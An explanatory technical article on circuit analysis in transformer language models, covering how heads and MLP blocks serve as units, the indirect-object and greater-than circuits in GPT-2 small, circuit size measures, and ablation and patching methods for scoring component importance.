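# Attention heads and MLP blocks as units of circuit analysis in transformers: definitions, importance scores and tests of completeness

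## How a transformer divides into components, and what a circuit is

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. The analyst identifies the internal parts responsible for it and the connections between them, then tests whether those parts account for the behaviour. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained models as well as their inputs and outputs. Analysts currently apply it mostly to transformers, the architecture behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the parts they study are usually attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks.

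Early work on circuits dealt with image models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to language models. It rewrote the transformer's arithmetic as an equivalent sum in which heads and MLP blocks are separate terms, and later surveys and experiments have largely kept that form.

### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in an embedding table, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

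The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable.

### The residual stream

Each layer holds several attention heads, which run in parallel, and then one MLP block. None of them overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream, and there is one such stream per token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer as two additions. With layers counted from 0, as is usual for GPT-2, they are

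$$r^{\text{mid}}_{\ell} = r_{\ell} + \sum_{h} a_{\ell,h}, \qquad r_{\ell+1} = r^{\text{mid}}_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

where $r_\ell$ is the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block. The MLP block takes $r^{\text{mid}}_\ell$ as its input, so the heads of its own layer can affect it. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another.

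Textbook descriptions of attention obscure this sum by stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that you get the same output if you cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products.

Applying the layer formula over and over, from the embedding $r_0$ to the last of $L$ layers, gives

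$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big)$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the final vector at each position is a sum of 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Since the unembedding is a linear map, each logit is also a sum of contributions from these components. In an invented example, the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by 3.0. The embedding contributes 0.1 to this gap, three heads contribute 2.0, 1.4 and −0.8, and the MLP blocks together contribute 0.3.

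Two complications keep this arithmetic from fully explaining the output. The first is layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the model applies to each component's input from the stream and again before the unembedding. Most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a division by the spread of the vector remains, and that divisor depends on every term in the sum. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable reweighting and concede that it makes contributions through different layers hard to compare. The second and more serious complication is that the split covers only what each component adds directly to the output. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing to the final logits and still matter a great deal, because heads in layer 8 compute something different without its output.

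Such long-range effects are normal in a transformer. An output stays in the stream, available to every later layer, unless a later component cancels it. How strongly a later component responds depends on how much its input weights read from the directions the earlier one wrote to. Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights to get "virtual weights", which can directly link any pair of layers. They also note that the stream must be crowded, because an MLP block typically has four times as many internal units (neurons) as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream.

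### What heads and MLP blocks do

An attention head moves information between token positions. It has four weight matrices, which fall into two pairs. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ decide which earlier positions the head draws on, and the value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ decide what it carries over from them. Leaving out the layer index, the head's output at position $i$ is

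$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, r_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(r_i W_Q)(r_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head forms a query from the stream at its own position and a key from the stream at each position up to and including that one. Where query and key match well, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is large, and researchers say that the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. The weights for a given $i$ sum to 1. The head then adds up the vectors $r_j W_V W_O$ in those proportions and writes the result into the stream at $i$.

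We can separate the two halves by recording the attention weights on one run and holding them fixed on a second. Each head is then a linear function of the residual stream.

Because queries, keys and values are all computed from the stream, an earlier head can influence a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Their best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has already copied information about "D" into the stream at the following token, "urs". This lets the induction head's query at the second "D" match the key at "urs", and the head raises the logit of "urs". The induction head's attention weights alone don't reveal its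 dependence on the previous-token head.

An MLP block works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. Without its bias terms, it computes

$$m_i = g\!\left(r^{\text{mid}}_i W_{\text{in}}\right) W_{\text{out}}$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe a neuron as a detector with an attached message: its column of $W_{\text{in}}$ tests the stream for a pattern, and its row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the neuron adds in proportion to how strongly it fires. Researchers associate MLP blocks with transforming features and recalling facts, though this is a tendency and no fixed division of labour.

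Freezing a head's attention weights leaves a readable linear map between tokens, but the nonlinearity in an MLP block prevents a similar simplification. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied models without MLP blocks, and called the omission a major weakness of their work. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Circuits

A graph can represent the whole computation. Its nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the first one's output can enter the second one's input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-2 as an example, with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as nodes. Because of the residual stream, edges also join components many layers apart. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of the nodes or edges that an analyst claims is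 responsible for some behaviour.

Researchers differ on what can count as a node. The work on image models used features, meaning directions in the network's internal space that stand for something recognisable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between two current lines of research. In the first, researchers look for a small set of heads and MLP blocks that is sufficient for a capability, which they specify as a dataset of prompts. In the second, they break MLP outputs into learned features and follow them through the model on a single prompt. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks belong mostly to the first line, so a claim about such a circuit applies to a particular dataset and may fail on other kinds of prompts.

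A subgraph can't compute anything by itself, because its heads take the full residual stream as input and most of that stream is missing without the other components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned a circuit $C$ into a testable function $C(x)$ by running the whole model on the prompt $x$, ablating every node outside $C$, and reading off the logits. Ablating a node means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task, in their case the node's average output over related prompts. Setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average as a constant. The same list of heads thus defines a different function for each choice of replacement value, so a circuit's score means little unless the researchers state which one they used.

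### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed this definition while studying one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and it remains a standard test case. For example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *The price of knowing how a network computes* on GPT-2 small and on five models of the same architecture with different random seeds.

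The prompts come from 15 templates, which Wang and colleagues filled with random names, places and objects, each one token long. The two names appear in either order in the first clause. Four positions matter most:

- IO, the indirect object ("Mary");
- S1, the first mention of the subject ("John");
- S2, the second mention of the subject;
- END, the last token of the prompt ("to"), where the model makes its prediction.

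The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it gives the indirect object the higher logit on 99.3% of them. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure compares only these two names, and the mean probability of the indirect object among all words in the vocabulary is only 49%.

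A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does something close to this with 26 heads, which they sort into seven groups. Papers usually label a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from 0, so L9H9 (written 9.9 in some papers) is head 9 in layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Attends to |
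|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | S2 | token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | END | names |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | END | varies |

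In the example sentence, the previous-token heads first write information about "John" into the stream at "went", the token after the first "John". The induction heads use this information in their keys. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads detect the repetition by separate routes, and both write a signal that includes the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads move that signal to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name movers and lowers their attention to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup name movers copy names mainly when the regular name movers are disabled.

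The S-inhibition heads affect the output more through the position they signal than through the name they signal. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when the replacement signaled the wrong position but the right name, and only to 1.77 when it signaled the right position but the wrong name.

The evidence for these roles is strongest for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through the value and output matrices of these heads, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and their explanation of the negative name movers, that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, is a guess. Later work by other researchers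 supports the proposed connections between the groups. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced credit for the answer backward through ordinary runs of the model, without ablation. On 100 prompts, each expected group appeared as an input to the right query, key or value in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of third or better. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likewise ranks L4H11 as the strongest influence on the keys of all five induction heads it identifies in GPT-2.

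The 26 heads perform the task with help from the MLP blocks, all of which Wang and colleagues left running in their main experiments. Ablating the first MLP block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any single later block has little effect, but ablating all the later blocks together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The published circuit explains how heads pass information to each other, but not what the MLP blocks contribute.

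Explaining another behaviour in a similar way requires finding out which heads and MLP blocks take part, how much each one matters to the output, and whether anything is missing. A circuit can be faithful, meaning that it scores well on its own, and still fail the test of completeness, because a model may have two mechanisms for the same job and a circuit with only one of them would still give the right answers.

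## Choosing the units: layers, heads, MLP blocks and the links between them

Before scoring any part of a model, an analyst has to decide how finely to divide it. Most circuit studies use heads and MLP blocks, but Khadka (2026) points out in *MechRL* that this is a modelling choice. An analyst could also split the same sum of vectors into whole layers or single neurons.

The choice of units can change which parts of a model appear necessary. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one node performs the task alone and two others always output −1 and +1, which the model adds to the result. Removing either of these two nodes spoils the answer, so both look necessary when treated separately. If the analyst merges them into a single node, its output is always 0 and the circuit doesn't need it.

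### Levels of detail

The table gives the number of nodes and edges in GPT-2 small at five levels. The edge counts include links from the embedding and to the logits, but the node counts exclude the embedding and the logits themselves.

| Units | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 12 | 91 |
| Attention sublayers and MLP blocks | 24 | 325 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 11,611 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, with separate query, key and value inputs | 156 | 32,491 |
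| Heads and MLP neurons | 37,008 | over 600 million |

The figure of 32,491 appears in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and it is easy to check. A head in layer $\ell$ can read from the embedding, from $12\ell$ earlier heads and from $\ell$ earlier MLP blocks, which makes $1 + 13\ell$ sources. There are 12 heads per layer with three inputs each, so the edges into heads number

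$$36 \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (1 + 13\ell) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$$

Another 1,014 edges run into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. The number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of edges. Twelve layers have 4,096 subsets, which is few enough to test them all. A set of 156 heads and MLP blocks has about $9 \times 10^{46}$.

Ablating a whole layer shows roughly at what depth a computation takes place, but not whether the layer moved information between positions or transformed it in place, since a layer does both. Treating the attention sublayer (all the heads in one layer) and the MLP block as separate nodes distinguishes these roles with only two nodes per layer. An attention sublayer still groups heads with opposite effects, though. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover, a negative name mover and four backup name movers, so ablating its attention sublayer shows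 only the heads' net effect on the indirect object task.

At the next level, each head is a separate unit, and its attention weights show which positions it draws on. A score for a whole head doesn't show how earlier components influence it. To find that out, the analyst has to treat the head's query, key and value inputs separately. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads, which carry information from the second "John" to the end of the prompt. Earlier heads affected them mainly through their value inputs. Three heads also acted through the keys, and none had a significant direct effect through the queries.

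An MLP block can be divided into its neurons' activations or into the coordinates of its output vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages computations to align with individual neurons. The output coordinates have no such special status. Even so, each neuron only adds a fixed vector in varying amounts, so a single neuron often performs only part of an operation.

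The finest units in common use are sparse features, which are directions that a separately trained model, usually a sparse autoencoder, finds in the activations. The autoencoder represents each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, but this sum is only an approximation. Researchers can often describe a feature in words, such as "the current sentence is a question".

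### Nodes, edges and paths

An edge means only that one component's output is available to another, so the graph connects nearly every pair of components, whether or not anything useful passes between them.

Two heads can both be important even if the edge from one to the other's query carries nothing. In a two-dimensional residual stream without normalisation, for example, head A might write the vector (3, 0), while head B, in a later layer, computes its query as the dot product of its input with (0, 1). A then contributes 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 to B's query. A may still be important because it raises the right answer's logit directly, and B because it responds to some other head.

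The indirect object circuit contains many such pairs. For example, the duplicate-token head L3H0 and the name mover L9H9 both belong to the circuit, and the graph has an edge from L3H0 to L9H9's query, but L3H0's signal reaches that query mainly through the S-inhibition heads.

A circuit defined by nodes can't express this distinction, because everything an included head writes reaches every later head in the circuit. A circuit defined by edges can. To run one, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use a corrupted prompt, which is a matched prompt with the task-relevant information changed. They set the input of each component $v$ to

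$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where the sum runs over all components $u$ with an edge to $v$. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit contains that edge and 0 if it doesn't, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The same head can thus send its real output to one component and a corrupted output to another.

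A path is a chain of edges. MLP block 10 can affect the logits directly or by changing what MLP block 11 computes. Path patching, which replaces a component's contribution along chosen paths only, can separate these two effects. There are too many paths to test them all. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or not. That gives $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths from the embedding to the logits, even with queries, keys and values merged. Researchers instead start from the logits and trace back only from components they have already found to matter.

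### Circuits with and without token positions

The graphs so far have one node per head, although a head runs at every position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues treated each pair of a head and a token position as its own node. Their circuit includes the induction heads only at the second "John" and the name movers only at the final "to". Most automatic methods instead sum each edge's scores over all positions in the prompt, then keep or drop the edge at every position.

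*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with adding up an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0, so the method drops it even though it matters at both positions. The total can also favour the wrong edge, because an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task with and without cancellation between positions, and the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. For the second problem, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

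Their alternative gives every component a separate node at each position. Ordinary edges carry output to a later component at the same position, but information moves between positions inside a head, so Haklay and colleagues add "crossing edges" to represent that movement. To score one, they replace a single key, value or query vector with its counterpart from the corrupted prompt, recompute the head's output, and estimate the effect on the answer.

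Prompts of different lengths are also a problem, because the fifth token may be a verb in one sentence and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. The span "subject" can hold "War" in one prompt and the longer "Black Plague" in another. They score an edge between two spans by summing the scores between their tokens and averaging over the prompts, so opposite effects within a span can still cancel. On three tasks and two models, the resulting circuits were smaller than circuits without positions at the same faithfulness, and schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people.

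A position-specific circuit is a narrower claim than a circuit without positions, because it specifies where each head contributes to the task in one type of sentence. Any other type needs a new schema. A circuit without positions looks more general, but much of that generality is untested, because it includes heads at positions where they may do nothing for the task.

### Comparing circuits of different kinds

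A circuit's relative size depends heavily on the unit counted. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 heads, which is 18% of the model's heads. Wang and colleagues calculate that it includes only 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and token positions.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose a common measure called the weighted edge count. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges. Including only some dimensions of its output counts as the same fraction of those edges:

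$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in the output of component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions that the circuit includes. Dividing this count by the number of edges in the whole model gives a percentage.

In the graph with 32,491 edges, a head in layer $\ell$ has $409 - 37\ell$ outgoing edges. The name mover L9H9 therefore counts as 76 edges, and a quarter of its output dimensions would count as 19. The duplicate-token head L0H1 counts as 409 because nearly the whole model comes after it, while L11H10 counts as 2 because only the last MLP block and the logits can receive its output. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit total 3,641 edges, or 11% of the graph's edges. Including the 12 MLP blocks that the circuit needs raises the total to 6,095, or 19%.

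The measure is a convention, and it makes node circuits look large because it counts every outgoing edge of each included node, useful or not. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is probably why node circuits do poorly in their benchmark.

### What head circuits leave to the MLP blocks

Whether MLP blocks count as units affects what a link between two heads represents. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running, so each one recomputed its output from what the remaining heads had written. Their path patching also let one head affect another through the MLP blocks between them, so a link between two heads may include computation done by those blocks.

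The 26 heads therefore perform most of the task provided that all 12 MLP blocks are working. The model can still do the task without any single block after the first, but not without all eleven. There are at least two possible explanations. The blocks may do overlapping work, so that the others can compensate when one is missing, or removing all eleven may disturb the residual stream so badly that nothing downstream works, whatever the task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

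In another well-known circuit, the MLP blocks perform the main computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. Their main measure was the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%. They made corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01", which removes the information about which years are too early.

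The analysis traced the circuit backwards from the logits. The largest direct contributions at the final position came from MLP blocks 8 to 11 and from head L9H1. An MLP block reads only its own position, so some head has to bring it information about the start year, which stands at an earlier position. The search for heads that act through the MLP blocks found L9H1 again, along with L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8 and L8H11. These heads attend to the "32" and raise the logit of "32" itself. The MLP blocks then use this signal to raise the logits of larger numbers. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above 32, and block 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after it.

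Two of the seven heads, L5H5 and L6H9, are also induction heads in the indirect object circuit. Their behaviour here fits that role. The prompt ends in "17" and the earlier "17" was followed by "32", so on their own these heads would push the model towards repeating the start year, which is a wrong answer.

Hanna and colleagues also measured how much performance dropped when they corrupted a block's direct path to the logits, and when they corrupted its paths through later MLP blocks:

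| MLP block | Drop via direct path | Drop via later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Block 8 is thus an important node, though its edge to the logits is fairly weak. Measuring only direct contributions would underestimate its importance.

When Hanna and colleagues fed real prompts only through the circuit's paths and corrupted prompts through everything else, the measure was 72.7%, not far below the full model. Swapping the two sets of prompts gave −36.6%. They then corrupted the 3,072 neurons in MLP block 10 one at a time, and most made almost no difference. None of the important neurons computes "greater than" alone, but the ten most important together produce a rough version of it.

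It is less clear how the neurons compute the comparison. Removing the dimensions of the blocks' inputs that hold the start years in numerical order changed the model's performance very little, even though this order looks like the obvious mechanism. The model also uses the same circuit when a prompt says that a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", and it predicts years later than YY, though only earlier ones make sense.

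The two circuits come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Finding a name in the prompt mostly requires moving information, while comparing numbers requires transforming it. But the comparison shows that a study limited to heads can miss the computation that produces the right answer. On the year task, it would have found only seven heads that copy the start year.

### Are heads natural units?

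The architecture sets the boundaries between heads, but after training one head may perform several functions or several heads may share one function, and there is evidence of both.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer, picked the ten features most closely tied to each head, and read text on which those features were active. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. This estimate depends on human judgement about ten features per head, and features that look different can share a mechanism. For example, the study found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction", which someone unfamiliar with induction might count as hundreds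 of roles.

If a head has several roles, ablating it disrupts them all. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that the experiment then shows that the head matters but not which function it serves. A well-chosen corrupted prompt reduces the problem, because replacing the head's output with its output on that prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts. This method doesn't show what the head does on other text.

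To study functions spread over several heads, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for each attention layer (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, the substitute has about 6,000 much simpler heads, of which 64 are active at any position. Each simple head writes in a single direction. About a quarter of them corresponded to pieces of several original heads. For example, one performs induction specifically for the word "you" and is split almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7.

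Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar result by splitting weights instead of activations. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are necessary on any given input. In the attention layers, a typical piece spans several heads. Even attention to the previous token, a standard example of a single head's function, was spread across several heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), an earlier study of factual recall, also considered whether heads are the correct unit. It noted that models often have several heads that seem to do the same job, such as the name movers, but left the search for clear cases in real models to future work.

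These findings make a good case for using learned features as units. If a function occupies half of one head and a third of another, a feature can describe it well but a list of whole heads cannot. Features also come closer to identifying what information passes along an edge, whereas a head circuit shows only that some information does.

Heads and MLP blocks are exact parts of the model, and their outputs add up to the residual stream with nothing left over. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves an error term, the difference between the real activation and its reconstruction, which has no known interpretation. To measure the effect of this error, Kissane and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with reconstructed attention outputs, one layer at a time. On a scale where 0% means deleting the layer's attention output and 100% means leaving it intact, the reconstructions preserved between 76% and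 99% of the model's predictive performance. The substitute layers of He, Wang and colleagues are also approximations. A circuit built from features from either method therefore describes a copy of the model that behaves somewhat differently, and a researcher who finds a mechanism missing can't immediately tell whether the error is in the circuit or the copy.

Features also need to outperform units that require no extra training, and so far they don't do so reliably. Arora and colleagues found that, with an attribution method suited to neurons, about 200 ordinary neurons were enough to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour almost perfectly on a test of subject-verb agreement. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. In a separate part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than the individual dimensions of the activation vectors for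 locating a specific intermediate result, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

Neurons are exact in the same sense as heads, but they exist only in MLP blocks, so this result doesn't help with attention. The weight pieces of Bushnaq and colleagues might help with it. These pieces add up to the original weights, with a remainder term to make the sum exact, though the study covers only one small model. For now, heads and MLP blocks are a sound choice for locating a computation. Labels such as "name mover" call for more caution, because they describe what a head does on one set of prompts.

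### Grouped queries and experts

Most of the circuits above come from GPT-2, whose layers differ from those of current models in two ways that affect the choice of units.

Many newer models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, use grouped-query attention. Each head has its own queries, but a group of heads shares one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads per layer and only 4 sets of keys and values, according to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025). A layer's output remains an exact sum over its query heads, as the equations in *PeekKV* (2026) show, so a single head can still serve as a node. But changing a shared key or value vector affects every head in the group. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 shared sets has 48 distinct inputs (32 queries, 8 keys and 8 values), compared with 96 if each head had its own keys and values. *A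 Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, accordingly labels query heads and key-value heads separately.

Sharing keys and values can also hide important heads. *A Implies B* (2024) studied logical reasoning in Mistral-7B, where four query heads share each set of keys and values. Replacing one head's output may have little effect, because other heads in its group may do a similar job and outweigh it. The study therefore also replaced the outputs of whole groups. This showed that the group containing heads 24 to 27 of layer 9 was important, and the study added heads 25 and 26 to its circuit after examining attention patterns. A group test alone can't show which heads in the group matter, since their queries differ.

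The other change concerns MLP blocks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for the experts it doesn't select. The block is again an exact sum, so single experts can serve as nodes. But $g_i$ depends on the input. Ablating a head in an early layer may change which experts run later on, and the effect of that switch then counts towards the head's importance.

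Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that the expert is a better unit than the neuron in mixture-of-experts models. They tested how well a single neuron can signal each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, in 12 models. Neurons in experts did consistently better than neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. The comparison somewhat favors mixture-of-experts models, because it takes the best expert from any layer and counts only the tokens that reach it. Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and many had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

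*RouterInterp* (2026) explains the router's choice of an expert through several sparse features rather than one role, and calls this superposed specialisation. Experts may therefore have the same problem as heads, where one expert can do several jobs even though it is an exact part of the model.

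## Measuring importance by ablating or replacing a component

In the basic experiment, the analyst runs a model twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with a single component's output replaced. The importance score is the resulting change in some measure of the model's output. The analyst must choose the replacement value, the run to insert it into and the output measure, and changing any of these choices can change which heads score highest.

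The replacement also has to happen at the right place in the code. Standard software for GPT-2 small joins the results of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one vector and then multiplies it by the output matrix. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes that head alone. After the multiplication, every number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing a block of 64 removes part of each head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on a task that involves copying repeated words. Across the 144 heads, the correct and mistaken scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their five highest-ranked heads did not overlap.

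*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the correct version with a switch for each head. In the notation used above, the attention output of layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\sum_h \xi_{\ell,h}\, a_{\ell,h}$$

where $\xi_{\ell,h}$ is 0 for an ablated head and 1 for the others.

### Choosing the replacement value

We can split a component's output on a prompt $x$ into its average over some reference set of prompts and a remainder:

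$$z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts of the output, $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$. Suppose a head writes 10.5 in some direction when the answer is "Mary" and 9.5 when it is "John". Zeroing the head moves the residual stream by about 10 in that direction, although the name accounts for a shift of only 0.5 either way. If later components depend on that constant 10, zero ablation disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task.

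The reference set determines which information mean ablation removes. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because every original prompt repeats a name. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the replacement kept the grammatical role of each position.

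The analyst can also replace a component's output with its actual output on a different prompt. Resample ablation picks that prompt at random from the reference set, while a matched corrupted prompt lets the analyst choose exactly what differs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Using activations from "The Louvre is in" tests which components handle the landmark, and using those from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests which ones handle the language. Replacing the output of a component that responds the same way to both prompts has no effect, however much the model needs that component.

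In causal tracing, researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, so they do not need to write a second prompt.

| Replacement | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything the component writes | nothing |
| Mean over a reference set | whatever varies within the set | whatever is constant in it |
| Output on a random prompt | information about the current prompt | whatever all prompts in the set share |
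| Output on a matched corrupted prompt | the chosen difference | everything the two prompts share |
| Output after noise in the embeddings | much of what depends on the noised tokens | information from the other tokens |
| Learned constant | all information about the current prompt | a fixed value that does the least damage |

The learned constant comes from Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They start from the question of how well the model could have performed without the component, and distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with what other components write and produce activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects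 the component's importance, so Li and Janson look for the constant that causes as little spoofing as possible:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(M_{c \leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_{c \leftarrow a}(x)$ is the prediction with the output of component $c$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart these two predictions are. The value $a^*$ is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

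No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, and the expected loss for a value drawn at random is an average of the losses for constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. This argument doesn't apply to activations taken from a matched corrupted prompt, because they still depend on the prompt under study. Li and Janson call replacement with such activations a partial ablation.

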